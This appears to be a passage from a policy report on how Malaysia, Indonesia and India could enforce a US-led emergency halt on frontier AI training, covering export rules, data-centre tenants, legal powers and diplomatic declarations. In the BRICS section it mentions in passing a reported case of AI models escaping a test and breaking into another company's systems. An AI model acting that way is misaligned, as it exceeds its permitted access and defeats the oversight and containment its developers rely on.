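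The planned disclosures would cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. This suits a government that wants to satisfy Washington and keep its chip licences, but it would leave gaps in a halt. A data centre that used Chinese chips might not have to declare them, even though a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would count them. Officials also can't tell from the number of chips a company has imported who is using them or whether they are training a model.

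The ministry says it will also gather customer information continually under the disclosure requirements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, thought the ministry's lack of data was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He suggested a secure, confidential reporting system so that officials could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Such a system would also be useful in a halt, provided somebody kept it up to date.

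Malaysia's full data-centre law will not be ready by the February deadline. The digital ministry expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027, if the cabinet approves it. Until the bill passes, Malaysia will have to depend on its existing powers and on what operators choose to reveal, including during any halt.

### Loans, listings and builders

Lenders and investors reacted faster than officials. Within weeks, lenders had frozen the loan for ByteDance's Nvidia hardware, and DayOne had put its listing on hold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule may affect companies that finance data centres, as well as those that own or supply them. Expected rent is a poor basis for a loan when the borrower's main customer might have to leave in February.

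Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told The Straits Times that investors had stayed in Johor but had "become more selective". RHB Investment Bank analysts expected chip orders to stay largely intact for the next six to twelve months for data centres already under construction or close to signing contracts. Malaysian builders had won a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data-centre contracts in 2026, and many of their clients are American.

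CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case, in which data-centre operations are disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction is postponed. The loss is small for an economy that was growing at about 5 per cent, partly because data centres employ few people once they are built and import most of their equipment. But data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, so the government would worry about investor confidence as well as short-term output.

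American investors accounted for about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment over the same nine months, and Chinese investors for about 38 billion. The Business Times reports that Kenanga's analysts expect demand for Malaysian data centres to shift further towards American customers and operators without Chinese links. They also think Malaysia could gain from hyperscalers that face restrictions on building in the United States and look for sites abroad.

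If American hyperscalers took over a larger part of Malaysia's capacity, a US halt order to their headquarters would stop more of it without any decision by the Malaysian government. The shift to American owners would take years, because most of it would come from new buildings, and the Chinese tenants with long leases are in existing ones. An American owner could still rent chips to a Chinese company below the threshold or with a licence.

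### The limits of the comparison with a halt

A halt led by the United States would resemble the rule in several ways. The order would come from a government that Malaysia has no duty to obey. Chinese tenants would probably be the hardest to deal with, and Malaysian officials would again have to find out who was using the chips. Operators would again look to their own government for instructions. Most of the differences would make a halt harder to carry out.

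| | Rule of November 2026 | US-led emergency halt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Companies, by headquarters and ownership | Computations, by size |
| Installed chips | Mostly keep running | Stop training, and possibly stop altogether |
| American companies | Exempt from one of the two licences | Probably the first to stop |
| Time allowed | 90 days for existing services | Hours or days |
| Reward for cooperation | Better prospects of buying chips | None, unless Washington offers one |
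| Who has to act | Mainly suppliers and chip owners | Tenants or operators, and the Malaysian government if they refuse |

The most important difference is the treatment of installed chips. BIS (2026) told genuine data-centre operators in May that its earlier guidance on advanced chips did not require them to stop using chips they already had "until further notice". The November rule is stricter, but its main penalty for existing services is still the loss of future supplies. That threat works on a normal business, but a company that cares mainly about finishing one training run could accept the loss, and such a company would be the most dangerous tenant in a halt.

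Washington could try to turn the rule into something closer to a halt order. The rule allows BIS to notify individual companies that they need a licence for specified items and destinations, and it treats a forbidden change in the use of installed chips as a transfer. BIS could add training above a certain size to the forbidden uses and send notices to the largest sites within days. But a training run already under way when the notice arrived would not be a change of use, so BIS would have to argue that continuing the run was itself forbidden. Its legal case would be even weaker than it already is for rentals.

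Time is nearly as important. During the 90 days that the rule allows, Chinese tenants in Malaysia could, by the high estimate, do about three times the computation that went into Grok 4. That is acceptable for a rule meant to slow Chinese companies over several years, but not for a halt meant to stop one dangerous system. Malaysia's quickest action in November, the same-day announcement about the seven companies, shows that it can prepare a message to every operator within hours. But Malaysia only promised to send advice, and most operators could easily do without the companies concerned.

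A halt would treat American companies less favourably than the rule does. That could help persuade Malaysia, because critics could not easily describe a halt as a way of giving American cloud companies an advantage in Johor. But Malaysia would also lose more business. Under the November rule, it could lose some Chinese business and expect American business to replace it. If a halt stopped both, no one would be left to rent the empty halls, and the second finance minister couldn't reassure investors by saying that the hyperscalers were mostly Western.

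The rule and a halt also differ in their stated purposes. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the Commerce Department said in November it was committed to promoting American technology worldwide for legitimate commercial use. On the day the rule came out, Trump defended selling chips less advanced than those it covers. Malaysia could obey the rule and keep expanding its data-centre industry with American approval. A halt would mean stopping some of the work that American officials had been encouraging. The promise of future chips might be worth less to Malaysia if nobody knew when training could resume, though it would still want chips for running existing models.

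China's reaction could make it easier or harder for Malaysia to comply with the rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. If Beijing directs its anger at Washington, Malaysia can comply with little diplomatic damage. But if Beijing threatened Malaysian exports or investment because operators were evicting Chinese tenants, Malaysia would have to choose between its two largest partners. This difficulty would mostly disappear in a halt that China had joined. If only the United States observed the halt, Beijing would have more reason to object than it has now, since its companies would be losing access to machines under an American policy it had rejected.

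The better test of Malaysia will come on 17 February. If BIS refuses a licence for a large Chinese tenant and the tenant's provider keeps serving it with existing chips, Malaysia could order the provider to stop, which would be much stronger evidence than anything it did in November. It could also leave the matter to Washington and let the provider risk its future chip supplies. BIS may avoid the question by granting licences under its case-by-case policy, or the tenant may leave quietly because its lenders insist. Even an eviction would have taken three months, giving the tenant time to copy its models and finish its work.

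## Indonesia: Chinese access to US chips and a divided foreign policy

Indonesia has much less data-centre capacity than Malaysia, but one Indonesian company's dealings with a Chinese customer are better documented than those of almost any operator in Johor. In 2025 Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, one of the country's largest telecom companies, bought Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow into China and rented them to a Shanghai start-up.

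### Data centres in Jakarta and Batam

Indonesia had about 580 MW of data-centre capacity in October 2026, and the government wants 1.3 GW by 2027–28, according to Jawa Pos' *Wamen Nezar* (2026). The newspaper puts Malaysia at about 3 GW, but the industry estimate of current capacity there is 1.4 GW, so the newspaper's figure may include unfinished sites. Indonesia therefore has roughly a fifth to two-fifths of Malaysia's capacity, and probably less than Johor alone.

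Only part of this capacity suits AI chips. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) expects Indonesia's "AI-ready" capacity to grow by 268 per cent to about 743 MW, which implies a starting point of roughly 200 MW. AI-ready data halls may not have any AI chips installed.

Most of Indonesia's data-centre industry is in and around Jakarta, where it serves the country's 280 million people as well as foreign customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run cloud services from there. Huawei's cloud business had three groups of data centres in the area in December 2025 and planned a fourth for 2026, according to The Jakarta Post's *Huawei Cloud to expand data centers in Indonesia next year* (2025). An industry figure quoted by Jakarta Globe (2026) called Greater Jakarta one of the few markets that attract both American and Chinese hyperscalers. A US halt order would stop the American companies' data centres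 there through their headquarters, but Huawei's would keep running.

Batam, an island about 20 kilometres from Singapore, competes more directly with Johor. DayOne and Princeton Digital Group operate in Johor and also have projects in Batam. A tenant that lost its space in Johor might seek space in Batam, but it would gain little under the US rule of November 2026, which puts Indonesia and Malaysia on the same list of five diversion-risk countries.

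Indosat is developing the largest AI project, Zankore, with its Qatari parent company, Ooredoo, as well as Nvidia and the Finnish equipment maker Nokia. The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026) gives a target of 1 GW, with about 200 MW due in the first half of 2027. At the ratio used earlier for Johor, 200 MW could power about 140,000 H100-equivalents, and more with the newer chips Zankore has chosen. That is nearly three times the low estimate for all Chinese tenants in Malaysia, but none of Zankore's planned capacity is running yet.

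### INF Tech's chips at Indosat

The Wall Street Journal revealed Indosat's deal with the Shanghai start-up INF Tech in November 2025. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California. Aivres sold Indosat 32 racks of servers for about $100 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Each rack held 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Aivres had also found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, which bought the servers only after INF Tech had signed a contract.

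INF Tech develops AI for finance and health care. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who also heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. The university reportedly had representatives in the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed.

| Company | Part in the deal | Response to the Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designed the chips and sold them to Aivres | Its compliance team clears partners before they receive shipments |
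| Aivres | Built the servers, found the customer and sold to Indosat | None |
| Indosat | Bought the servers and installed them in Jakarta | American and Chinese customers go through the same regulation |
| INF Tech | Rented the computing power | It does no military research and complies with US export controls |

The servers in the deal almost certainly went to Indonesia. Tom's Hardware places them at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025, and the Wall Street Journal's summary line, reprinted in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), also places them in Indonesia. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* instead reports that they arrived in China.

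Lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules, mainly because of where the chips were located. Indosat was not a Chinese company and kept the chips in Indonesia, and the rules still generally allowed Chinese firms to rent chips abroad. Indosat, INF Tech and Fudan University were not on the Entity List. As a US company, Aivres could sell American chips even though Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owned a third of its parent.

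A Biden-era rule might have let the US government examine the deal beforehand. PC Gamer reports that a former senior export official told the Journal the rule would have let the government scrutinise chip buyers as well as the exporter. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left the checking to the companies.

BIS's contested new reading of its older rules has since made the legal position less secure. BIS now says a licence was always required if INF Tech used more than half of the data centre's computing power. INF Tech may have done so, because Indosat bought these racks with it as the customer, but that depends on what else was in the data centre.

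### The same deal under the November 2026 rule

The new rule would cover the arrangement, because INF Tech's 2,304 chips come to about seven times the threshold of 12 million TPP. Indosat could rent at most four of the 32 racks to Chinese customers without a licence. The exception for recommender systems would not apply, because INF Tech's work is in finance and science.

If INF Tech is still a customer, Indosat has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Indosat would also need a licence to repeat the deal with new chips, simply because it is in Indonesia and has no American parent.

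Losing future supplies of Nvidia chips would hurt Indosat far more than losing INF Tech. In September Indosat arranged a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Zankore, about 30 times what it paid for the servers in 2025, and the project is useless without those chips. If Indosat put its commercial interests first, it would probably drop INF Tech rather than risk the project, whatever the Indonesian government thought.

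That influence depends on Indosat still expecting to receive the chips. Zankore's lenders are asking whether the company can legally import and use them. The lenders have stalled the loan's syndication, in which the first banks share the loan with others, and Zankore has not drawn any of it, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia has told server makers to stop deliveries to Indonesia and three of its neighbours, perhaps only while Nvidia works out how to comply. If deliveries never resumed, Washington would have less influence.

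In a halt, the INF Tech arrangement would be easier to stop than most of those in Johor. Indosat owns the chips, runs the site and knows its customer, so it could end the computation in minutes. The US government could also write its order to cover American citizens abroad, as some export rules already do. That would bind Qi personally, even if it did not bind his company.

The installation is small by frontier standards. Its chips are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and could do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly 3 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4. But they could pass the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in five and a half days, so Indosat would have to act within the first week of a halt that strict.

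### Ties with both powers

Indonesian governments have called their non-aligned foreign policy "free and active" since 1948. The present government has moved closer to both China and the United States. It joined BRICS as a full member, and in April 2026 it signed a defence partnership with the United States that expands joint exercises.

BRICS membership does not oblige Indonesia to host Chinese companies or oppose American policy. But in a July 2025 statement on AI, the group's leaders put the United Nations at the centre of global governance and stressed developing countries' access to the technology. A Security Council mandate for a halt would fit that position much better than a US order, though Indonesia could still object to a halt that froze its own industry at an early stage.

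Most of China's economic weight in Indonesia is outside computing. Chinese companies dominate the processing of Indonesian nickel, a metal used in batteries and stainless steel, and a Chinese-led project built the high-speed railway between Jakarta and Bandung. Chinese involvement in data centres is newer, and Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators expanding in Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Indonesia could evict one Chinese data-centre tenant without endangering the nickel plants, but if Beijing objected to a halt as a whole, Indonesia would have to consider the risk to those plants.

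Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States, by contrast, draws the two countries closer. In a July 2025 joint statement, published by the American Presidency Project, the two governments promised to cooperate on export controls and investment security. They signed the full agreement in February 2026. The White House fact sheet *Trump Administration Finalizes Trade Deal with Indonesia* (2026) summarises the commitment as cooperation to "ensure adequate export controls". That is vaguer than Malaysia's promise to align with all American export controls, but the fact sheet has no legal force, and Indonesia's obligations depend on the wording of the agreement itself.

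The trade agreement also has to take effect first. Wantimpres, Indonesia's presidential advisory council, explains in *Indonesia and United States Agree on Reciprocal Trade Agreement* that this happens 90 days after both countries complete their legal procedures, including consultation with the Indonesian parliament. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Indonesia and US Sign Trade Deal*, expected ratification in the second half of 2026. In August the agreement was still unratified, and the law firm DFDL, in *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, described it as "live but contested", partly because its obligations fall much more heavily on Indonesia. Even if parliament ratified it in December, the 90 days would run past the February deadline for existing Chinese tenants.

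### Indonesia's response to the listing

On 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule, Digital Minister Meutya Hafid said that Indonesia respected other countries' decisions and was trying to understand American concerns. She also called Indonesia "a friend of the US" and a non-aligned country, and said that it used the chips in accordance with international law (The Jakarta Post's *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs* (2026)). That last claim was safe to make, because the dispute is about American law and no treaty forbids renting chips to Chinese companies.

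The next day, the government's communications agency went a little further, telling CNA (*US AI chip export curbs*) that it expected companies in Indonesia to "comply with applicable trade and export control requirements". But it mentioned legal action only for breaches of Indonesian law, and did not say whether American requirements counted as "applicable". A week later, Malaysia's second finance minister said much more plainly that Malaysia would comply.

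By 27 November, eight days after the rule took effect, Meutya had announced three steps, according to Jawa Pos' *AS Perketat Ekspor Chip AI ke Indonesia, Komdigi Siapkan Tiga Langkah* (2026). Ministries, which still had no joint position, would agree on one. The government would also strengthen enforcement and the oversight of data centres, and talk to Washington about licences.

The second step is the most relevant to a halt. Meutya urged operators to know who their customers are and what they use the computing power for, a principle she called "Know Your Customer's Workload". This goes further than Malaysia's planned count of GPUs. An Indonesian operator that followed her advice could tell officials on the first day of a halt which customers were training models. But she only encouraged this, and operators would have to rely mainly on what customers told them.

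Banks may enforce it sooner than the ministry does. A lawyer at Reed Smith told Reuters that, as lenders tighten their conditions, operators may start asking customers to say who will use the capacity and to report any change in use. The information would then be in contracts and loan files, and officials could demand it if they had the authority and knew whom to ask.

The American investigation of Megaspeed has also reached Indonesia, where the FBI asked police to look into the company's local subsidiary. The Straits Times reported that officers had searched the subsidiary's office earlier in 2026 and that, according to a senior Indonesian official, they found server racks but no GPUs. The police said on 17 November that they had received the request but had not searched anything in connection with the case (The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre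 investment* (2026)). One of these accounts must be wrong or incomplete. If the newspaper is right, the officers came too late or the chips were never there.

None of these statements addresses a halt or slowdown in AI, and officials' other remarks in 2026 are mostly about catching up. In July the deputy digital minister, Nezar Patria, warned that Indonesia was "nowhere in the global supply chain" for AI (The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia nowhere in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says* (2026)). In October he compared the role of computing power in the digital economy to that of electricity. A government with these worries would probably ask how long a halt would last and whether Indonesia could keep building data centres during it.

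Indonesia already has some reason to feel unfairly treated. The Jakarta Post's editorial *Chip diplomacy* (2026) warned that the country could become "collateral damage" in a contest it can do little to influence. It reported that an investment category made up largely of data centres brought in 195.7 trillion rupiah ($10.7 billion) from January to September 2026, or 12.7 per cent of all investment. It also noted that Trump had threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. Such a tax would discourage American owners, whose sites a US halt order could stop most easily, and would leave more of the market to owners from other countries.

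### Power to order a shutdown

Data-centre companies in Indonesia get their business licences through a national online system run by the investment ministry, and Meutya's ministry supervises digital services. A 2020 regulation requires private online services, including cloud companies, to register with her ministry and to give officials access to systems and data for supervision. Registration identifies the service but not its customers or the chips they use. After the US rule came out, Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the think tank CSIS Indonesia, told CNA that the government should go through import data to find out how many AI chips had entered the country, who was using them and in which data centres, which officials had evidently not yet done.

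The ministry has been willing to act against foreign companies. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam for failing to register, then quickly restored PayPal after users complained that they could not reach their money. Blocking would be little use in a halt, however, because it keeps people in Indonesia from reaching a website. A training run in Jakarta does not depend on that access and would continue.

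A 2024 amendment to the Electronic Information and Transactions Law looks more useful. It allows the government to order operators of electronic systems to adjust their systems or take "certain actions" to keep the digital environment safe and fair, with fines and suspension for those that refuse. Parliament wrote it with online platforms in mind, and a court might not accept that it covers training an AI model. But on its face it is broad enough for the ministry to send Indosat an order within a day. It would be harder to use against a colocation operator that provides only space and power, which could argue that the computer system belongs to its tenant. The government would then have to get PLN, the state electricity company, to disconnect the site, which would be slower.

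Indonesia would have more trouble keeping the machines in the country. Maria Monica Wihardja of Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA that it is the only one of the four South-East Asian countries on the US list without a dedicated framework for controlling strategic goods. It relies on customs rules and sector regulations, so a company might re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences. The government says it is drafting a framework. Until it takes effect, an owner trying to move servers beyond the reach of a halt would face fewer legal obstacles in Indonesia than in Malaysia, where exporters of advanced chips may at least have to give 30 days' notice.

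The ministry that would have to give the orders has a personal link to Indosat, the company most likely to receive them. Nezar, the deputy minister, became Indosat's president commissioner, the chair of the board that supervises management, in May 2025, according to IDNFinancials (2025). If he still holds both posts, he could pass an urgent request to Indosat's management with a single phone call, but he would also have to weigh a shutdown against the interests of a company he is supposed to look after.

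## India: close to Washington on supply chains, opposed to a pause

In September 2026, Indian officials said their country should not pause AI work. Malaysian and Indonesian officials do not seem to have said publicly whether theirs should. In November, India signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. India can easily hold both positions while Washington also opposes a pause, but they would conflict if the United States led a halt.

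### The IT ministry's answer

On 21 September 2026, unnamed sources at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that India was not at the frontier and that there was "no reason we should pause any of our research". The agency had asked whether the government was considering slowing down because of the global alarm about AI. In the agency's report, which Business Standard carried as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), the sources also said that they were concerned about safety, but that India mainly aimed to build applications and models that work for its own people.

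These remarks are not attributed to a named official, so they are weaker evidence than a minister's statement. Four days earlier, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said that AI needed regulation, primarily to protect users. He thought it was much harder to imagine how to keep AI safe than how to secure a physical technology such as nuclear. The agency's report does not quote him on whether any work should stop.

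The sources were also talking only about Indian research. They did not say whether the government would stop an American company from training a frontier model in Hyderabad, and their reasoning could support either answer. If frontier models are the problem, training one in India is part of it, whoever owns the machines. But the government also wants foreign companies to do their computing in India. Its February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres.

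Their reason for not pausing could also stop applying. Sarvam, a government-backed Indian AI company, plans a model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. DeepSeek-V3, whose training exceeded the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, has 671 billion. Training Sarvam's model would probably exceed that limit too, though the model would still be well short of the frontier.

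### Arguments for carrying on and for a pause

Ravi Venkatesan, founder of an Indian policy institute, gives the main economic argument against restraint in CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. India imports its most capable AI, so if it held back alone, foreign companies would keep selling to Indian customers. He says restraint "would only slow down Indian firms and workers" and expects small and informal businesses to lose the most.

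That is a good argument against restraint by India alone, but a much weaker one against a US-led halt. American companies would stop first, so Indian ones would not be giving way to them. Venkatesan is also mainly concerned about adoption, and a halt on training would let Indian businesses keep using existing models. His worry would apply in full if the halt also stopped companies from running models. CNA puts the revenue of India's IT and business-process industry at about $315 billion in the 2026 financial year, and its foreign clients already expect AI to make the work faster and cheaper.

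Two technology executives want India to keep developing AI for strategic reasons. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, reports that Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, called AI a "weapon system" and wants India to speed up while building its own defences against AI-assisted attacks. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and does not want India locked into the rivalry between the United States and China. Vembu's advice would be hard to follow if only one of those two countries halted, because India would look like it was taking a side whether it stopped or continued.

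The Pioneer, an Indian newspaper, published the opposite case a week before the ministry's remarks. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), MK argues that India should open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary, verifiable agreement to slow down. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, governments would agree on capability levels that would trigger more testing or a temporary halt, and the agreement would have a fixed review date. MK also argues that countries outside the frontier deserve a say because they will have to deal with the disruption.

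MK's condition is that a pause must not protect the lead of American and Chinese companies, so India should ask in return for wider access to AI, public computing and systems in local languages. Indian officials would probably share this condition. MK does not mention data centres. Hosting them gives India less bargaining power than it might seem, because a US order could stop the American-owned ones without India's help.

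### The BRICS declaration of New Delhi

India hosted the leaders of the eleven BRICS countries in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026. They unanimously adopted a 140-paragraph declaration, which is the closest thing to a recent joint position on AI by India, Indonesia and China. Malaysia is a BRICS partner country, not one of the eleven members.

The declaration describes AI as an immense opportunity for economic growth. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes the central passage, which calls for international cooperation on access to AI "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", and on "mitigating potential risks". Other passages cover misinformation, deepfakes and intellectual property in AI training, including fair payment for rights holders. The declaration also discusses AI in electricity grids, factories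 and finance, according to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026).

MK complains that the declaration offers no restraint on frontier development, and the passages that Mint and The Tribune quote do not mention a pause, a limit on training or a way to respond to a dangerous model. Timing partly explains the omission, since Amodei's first call for a slower pace appeared on the day the leaders adopted the text. But the drafters had several weeks to react to OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI company.

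*Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the leaders' main commitment on AI was to carry out the AI governance statement BRICS issued in July 2025. The statement calls for countries to cooperate "to avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains". If Washington tried to enforce a halt by withholding chips, any member could call the policy such a barrier. The objection would be weaker against a joint US-China halt, because China adopted the text too.

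In *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026), the leaders support the central role of the United Nations, and China and Russia repeat their support for India's wish for a greater role there, including in the Security Council. India has no permanent seat on the Council, and a Council mandate for a halt would come from a body whose membership India has spent decades trying to change.

India took a similar line when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February. The summit declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has seven themes: skills, access, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, economic growth and the trustworthiness of AI systems. The last of these has the most to do with safety.

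### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The BRICS leaders also promised to cooperate more deeply towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". Nine weeks later, India joined the United States and eight other countries in signing a declaration that called the signatories "aligned partners". Signing both fits India's foreign policy, which Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) describes as strategic autonomy and a long-held commitment to hedging.

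The second declaration came from Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding text with the United States in December 2025, and India joined two months later. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that the group has since grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names India among the members but not Malaysia or Indonesia.

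The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is about theft, smuggling and hostile control. It covers sensitive technologies, from chips to know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. It calls protecting them a "shared endeavor". The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), does not mention a pause or any limit on training.

Washington might still try to use the declaration in a halt. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes those whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse could pose significant risks" to the signatories' security, and an American official could call a dangerous training run misuse. But the signatories promise only to cooperate on enforcing "our respective policies", and India has no policy against large training runs to enforce. One of the five planned working groups, on the security and resilience of AI, might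 be more useful. If it meets regularly, American officials would at least have contacts in New Delhi.

Another Pax Silica text would make it harder for Washington to request a halt. In June, 35 economies signed a US-backed declaration that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. India belongs to Pax Silica, but that does not prove it signed the declaration. Either way, an American request to stop training would reverse what Washington had urged on its partners a few months earlier.

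China responded mildly to the November declaration. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, and her quoted remarks do not single out India (VOA, 2026). Joining a group that protects supply chains has therefore done India little harm so far, and India might get better access to chips and minerals in return. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* suggests judging the declaration by whether that access changes.

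India's small number of known Chinese customers for AI chips is a likelier reason for its absence from the US list of five diversion-risk countries than its membership of Pax Silica. Membership cannot be the whole reason, because Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration on 15 November and appeared on the list the next day. US policy towards India could also change. The Biden-era chip rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, would have limited how many AI chips India could import.

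### Chinese tenants

Few Chinese companies are known to use Indian data centres for AI. After a deadly border clash with China in June 2020, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, so ByteDance has no Indian TikTok users to serve. India had already begun to require government approval for investment from countries on its land border. Alibaba's cloud business closed its data centres in Mumbai in 2024. Tencent's cloud business has also offered services from Mumbai. No prominent report describes a Chinese company training models in India on the scale reported in South-East Asia.

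A Chinese company could be renting chips in India without any public report of it, by going through an intermediary as Tencent reportedly did in Japan. But even a large unreported Chinese tenant would probably be small compared with ByteDance in Johor. In a US-only halt, the Indian government would be arguing with Washington mostly about American and Indian users of India's data centres.

### Sites in operation and sites announced

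India had about 1.5 GW of data-centre capacity in 2025, roughly four times as much as in 2020. That is close to the industry estimate for Malaysia, which has less than a fortieth of India's population. More than half of India's capacity is in and around Mumbai, where many undersea cables land. Much of the national total serves Indian banks, shops and video services, and only a small part is known to hold AI chips.

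The government subsidises AI computing for Indian companies and researchers through the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. Private providers own the chips and rent them out at reduced prices. By late 2025 they had offered the mission about 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 Vaishnaw promised 20,000 more. If all 38,000 were H100s, which they are not, they would need about 53 MW, less than 4 per cent of the national total.

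The mission had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours by July 2026, Kumari reports. If every hour were on an H100, this would come to about

9.3 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is less than 3 per cent of the computation used to train Grok 4, for all the projects together. The figure for hours may be incomplete. In 2025 the mission granted Sarvam 4,096 H100s, which would use up 9.3 million hours in about three months. Even if the true total were ten times as large, it would be about a quarter of one Grok 4. Officials are therefore right that government-supported research in India is far from the frontier.

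The foreign projects are much larger, but most of their capacity is not running yet. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion between 2026 and 2030 on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, with a planned capacity of around 1 GW. If all of that power went to AI chips, it could run about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than the high estimate for all Chinese tenants in Malaysia. Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for India over four years in December 2025 and planned to open its largest Indian cloud region, in Hyderabad, in mid-2026. Amazon said the same week that it would invest $35 billion in India by 2030, but that figure covers its shops and warehouses as well as data centres.

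Indian conglomerates have announced even larger sums. At the February 2026 summit, Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. The plans that a halt in the next year or two would have to stop are much smaller. Reliance expected 120 MW at Jamnagar, in the western state of Gujarat, in the second half of 2026. Yotta, a data-centre company owned by an Indian property group, ordered 20,736 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and planned to switch them on by August. OpenAI agreed to take 100 MW from a subsidiary of Tata Consultancy Services, with an option to expand to 1 GW.

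### Which sites a US order would reach

| Site | Stage | Who controls the machines | Who could stop them in a US-only halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud regions in Mumbai, Delhi, Hyderabad and other cities | Operating | The American company | Its headquarters |
| Microsoft, new Hyderabad region | Planned opening mid-2026 | Microsoft | Its headquarters |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | Announced October 2025, to be built by 2030 | Google, with Adani and the telecom company Airtel as partners | Google's headquarters |
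| OpenAI in Tata's data centres | Announced February 2026 | OpenAI as the tenant, Tata as the operator | OpenAI, or Tata by cutting the power |
| Yotta's Blackwell Ultra chips | Planned opening August 2026 | Yotta, with Nvidia as a large customer | Nvidia for the part it rents, New Delhi for the rest |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | First 120 MW planned for late 2026 | Reliance and its tenants | New Delhi, except for American tenants |
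| IndiaAI Mission chips | About 38,000 offered by late 2025 | Private providers | Mostly New Delhi, which can also end the subsidy |

The US government could enforce a halt at most of the largest foreign projects through their owners or tenants. Yotta's chips are the main near-term exception. If each performs about as well as a B200, the order is equivalent to 47,000 H100s, nearly as many as the low estimate for all Chinese tenants in Malaysia. Together, the chips could reach the 10²⁴-operation limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about 15 hours. Nvidia agreed to rent a large part of the installation for its own cloud service, so an order to Nvidia would stop some of the computing, but Yotta could legally continue the rest.

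The Indian government might still object to an order that bypassed it. In July 2025, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft cut off the refiner's email and other services. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. The case shows that a foreign decision can quickly take effect in India through an American company, and that the company may restore service under pressure. Few Indian customers would notice at first if a halt stopped only training, but if it also stopped companies from running models, many more Indian businesses would have a reason to sue than in the Nayara case.

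### Powers over computers and electricity

Indian officials may find it easier than Malaysian officials to learn who is using a data centre. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, told data centres and cloud companies to record their customers' verified names, ownership and purpose for hiring the service. They must keep the records for five years after a customer leaves. The agency can demand information from data centres under section 70B of the Information Technology Act 2000, and anyone who refuses can face up to a year in prison. But a customer may have given a purpose as vague as "software development", and the records may not include an intermediary's own customers.

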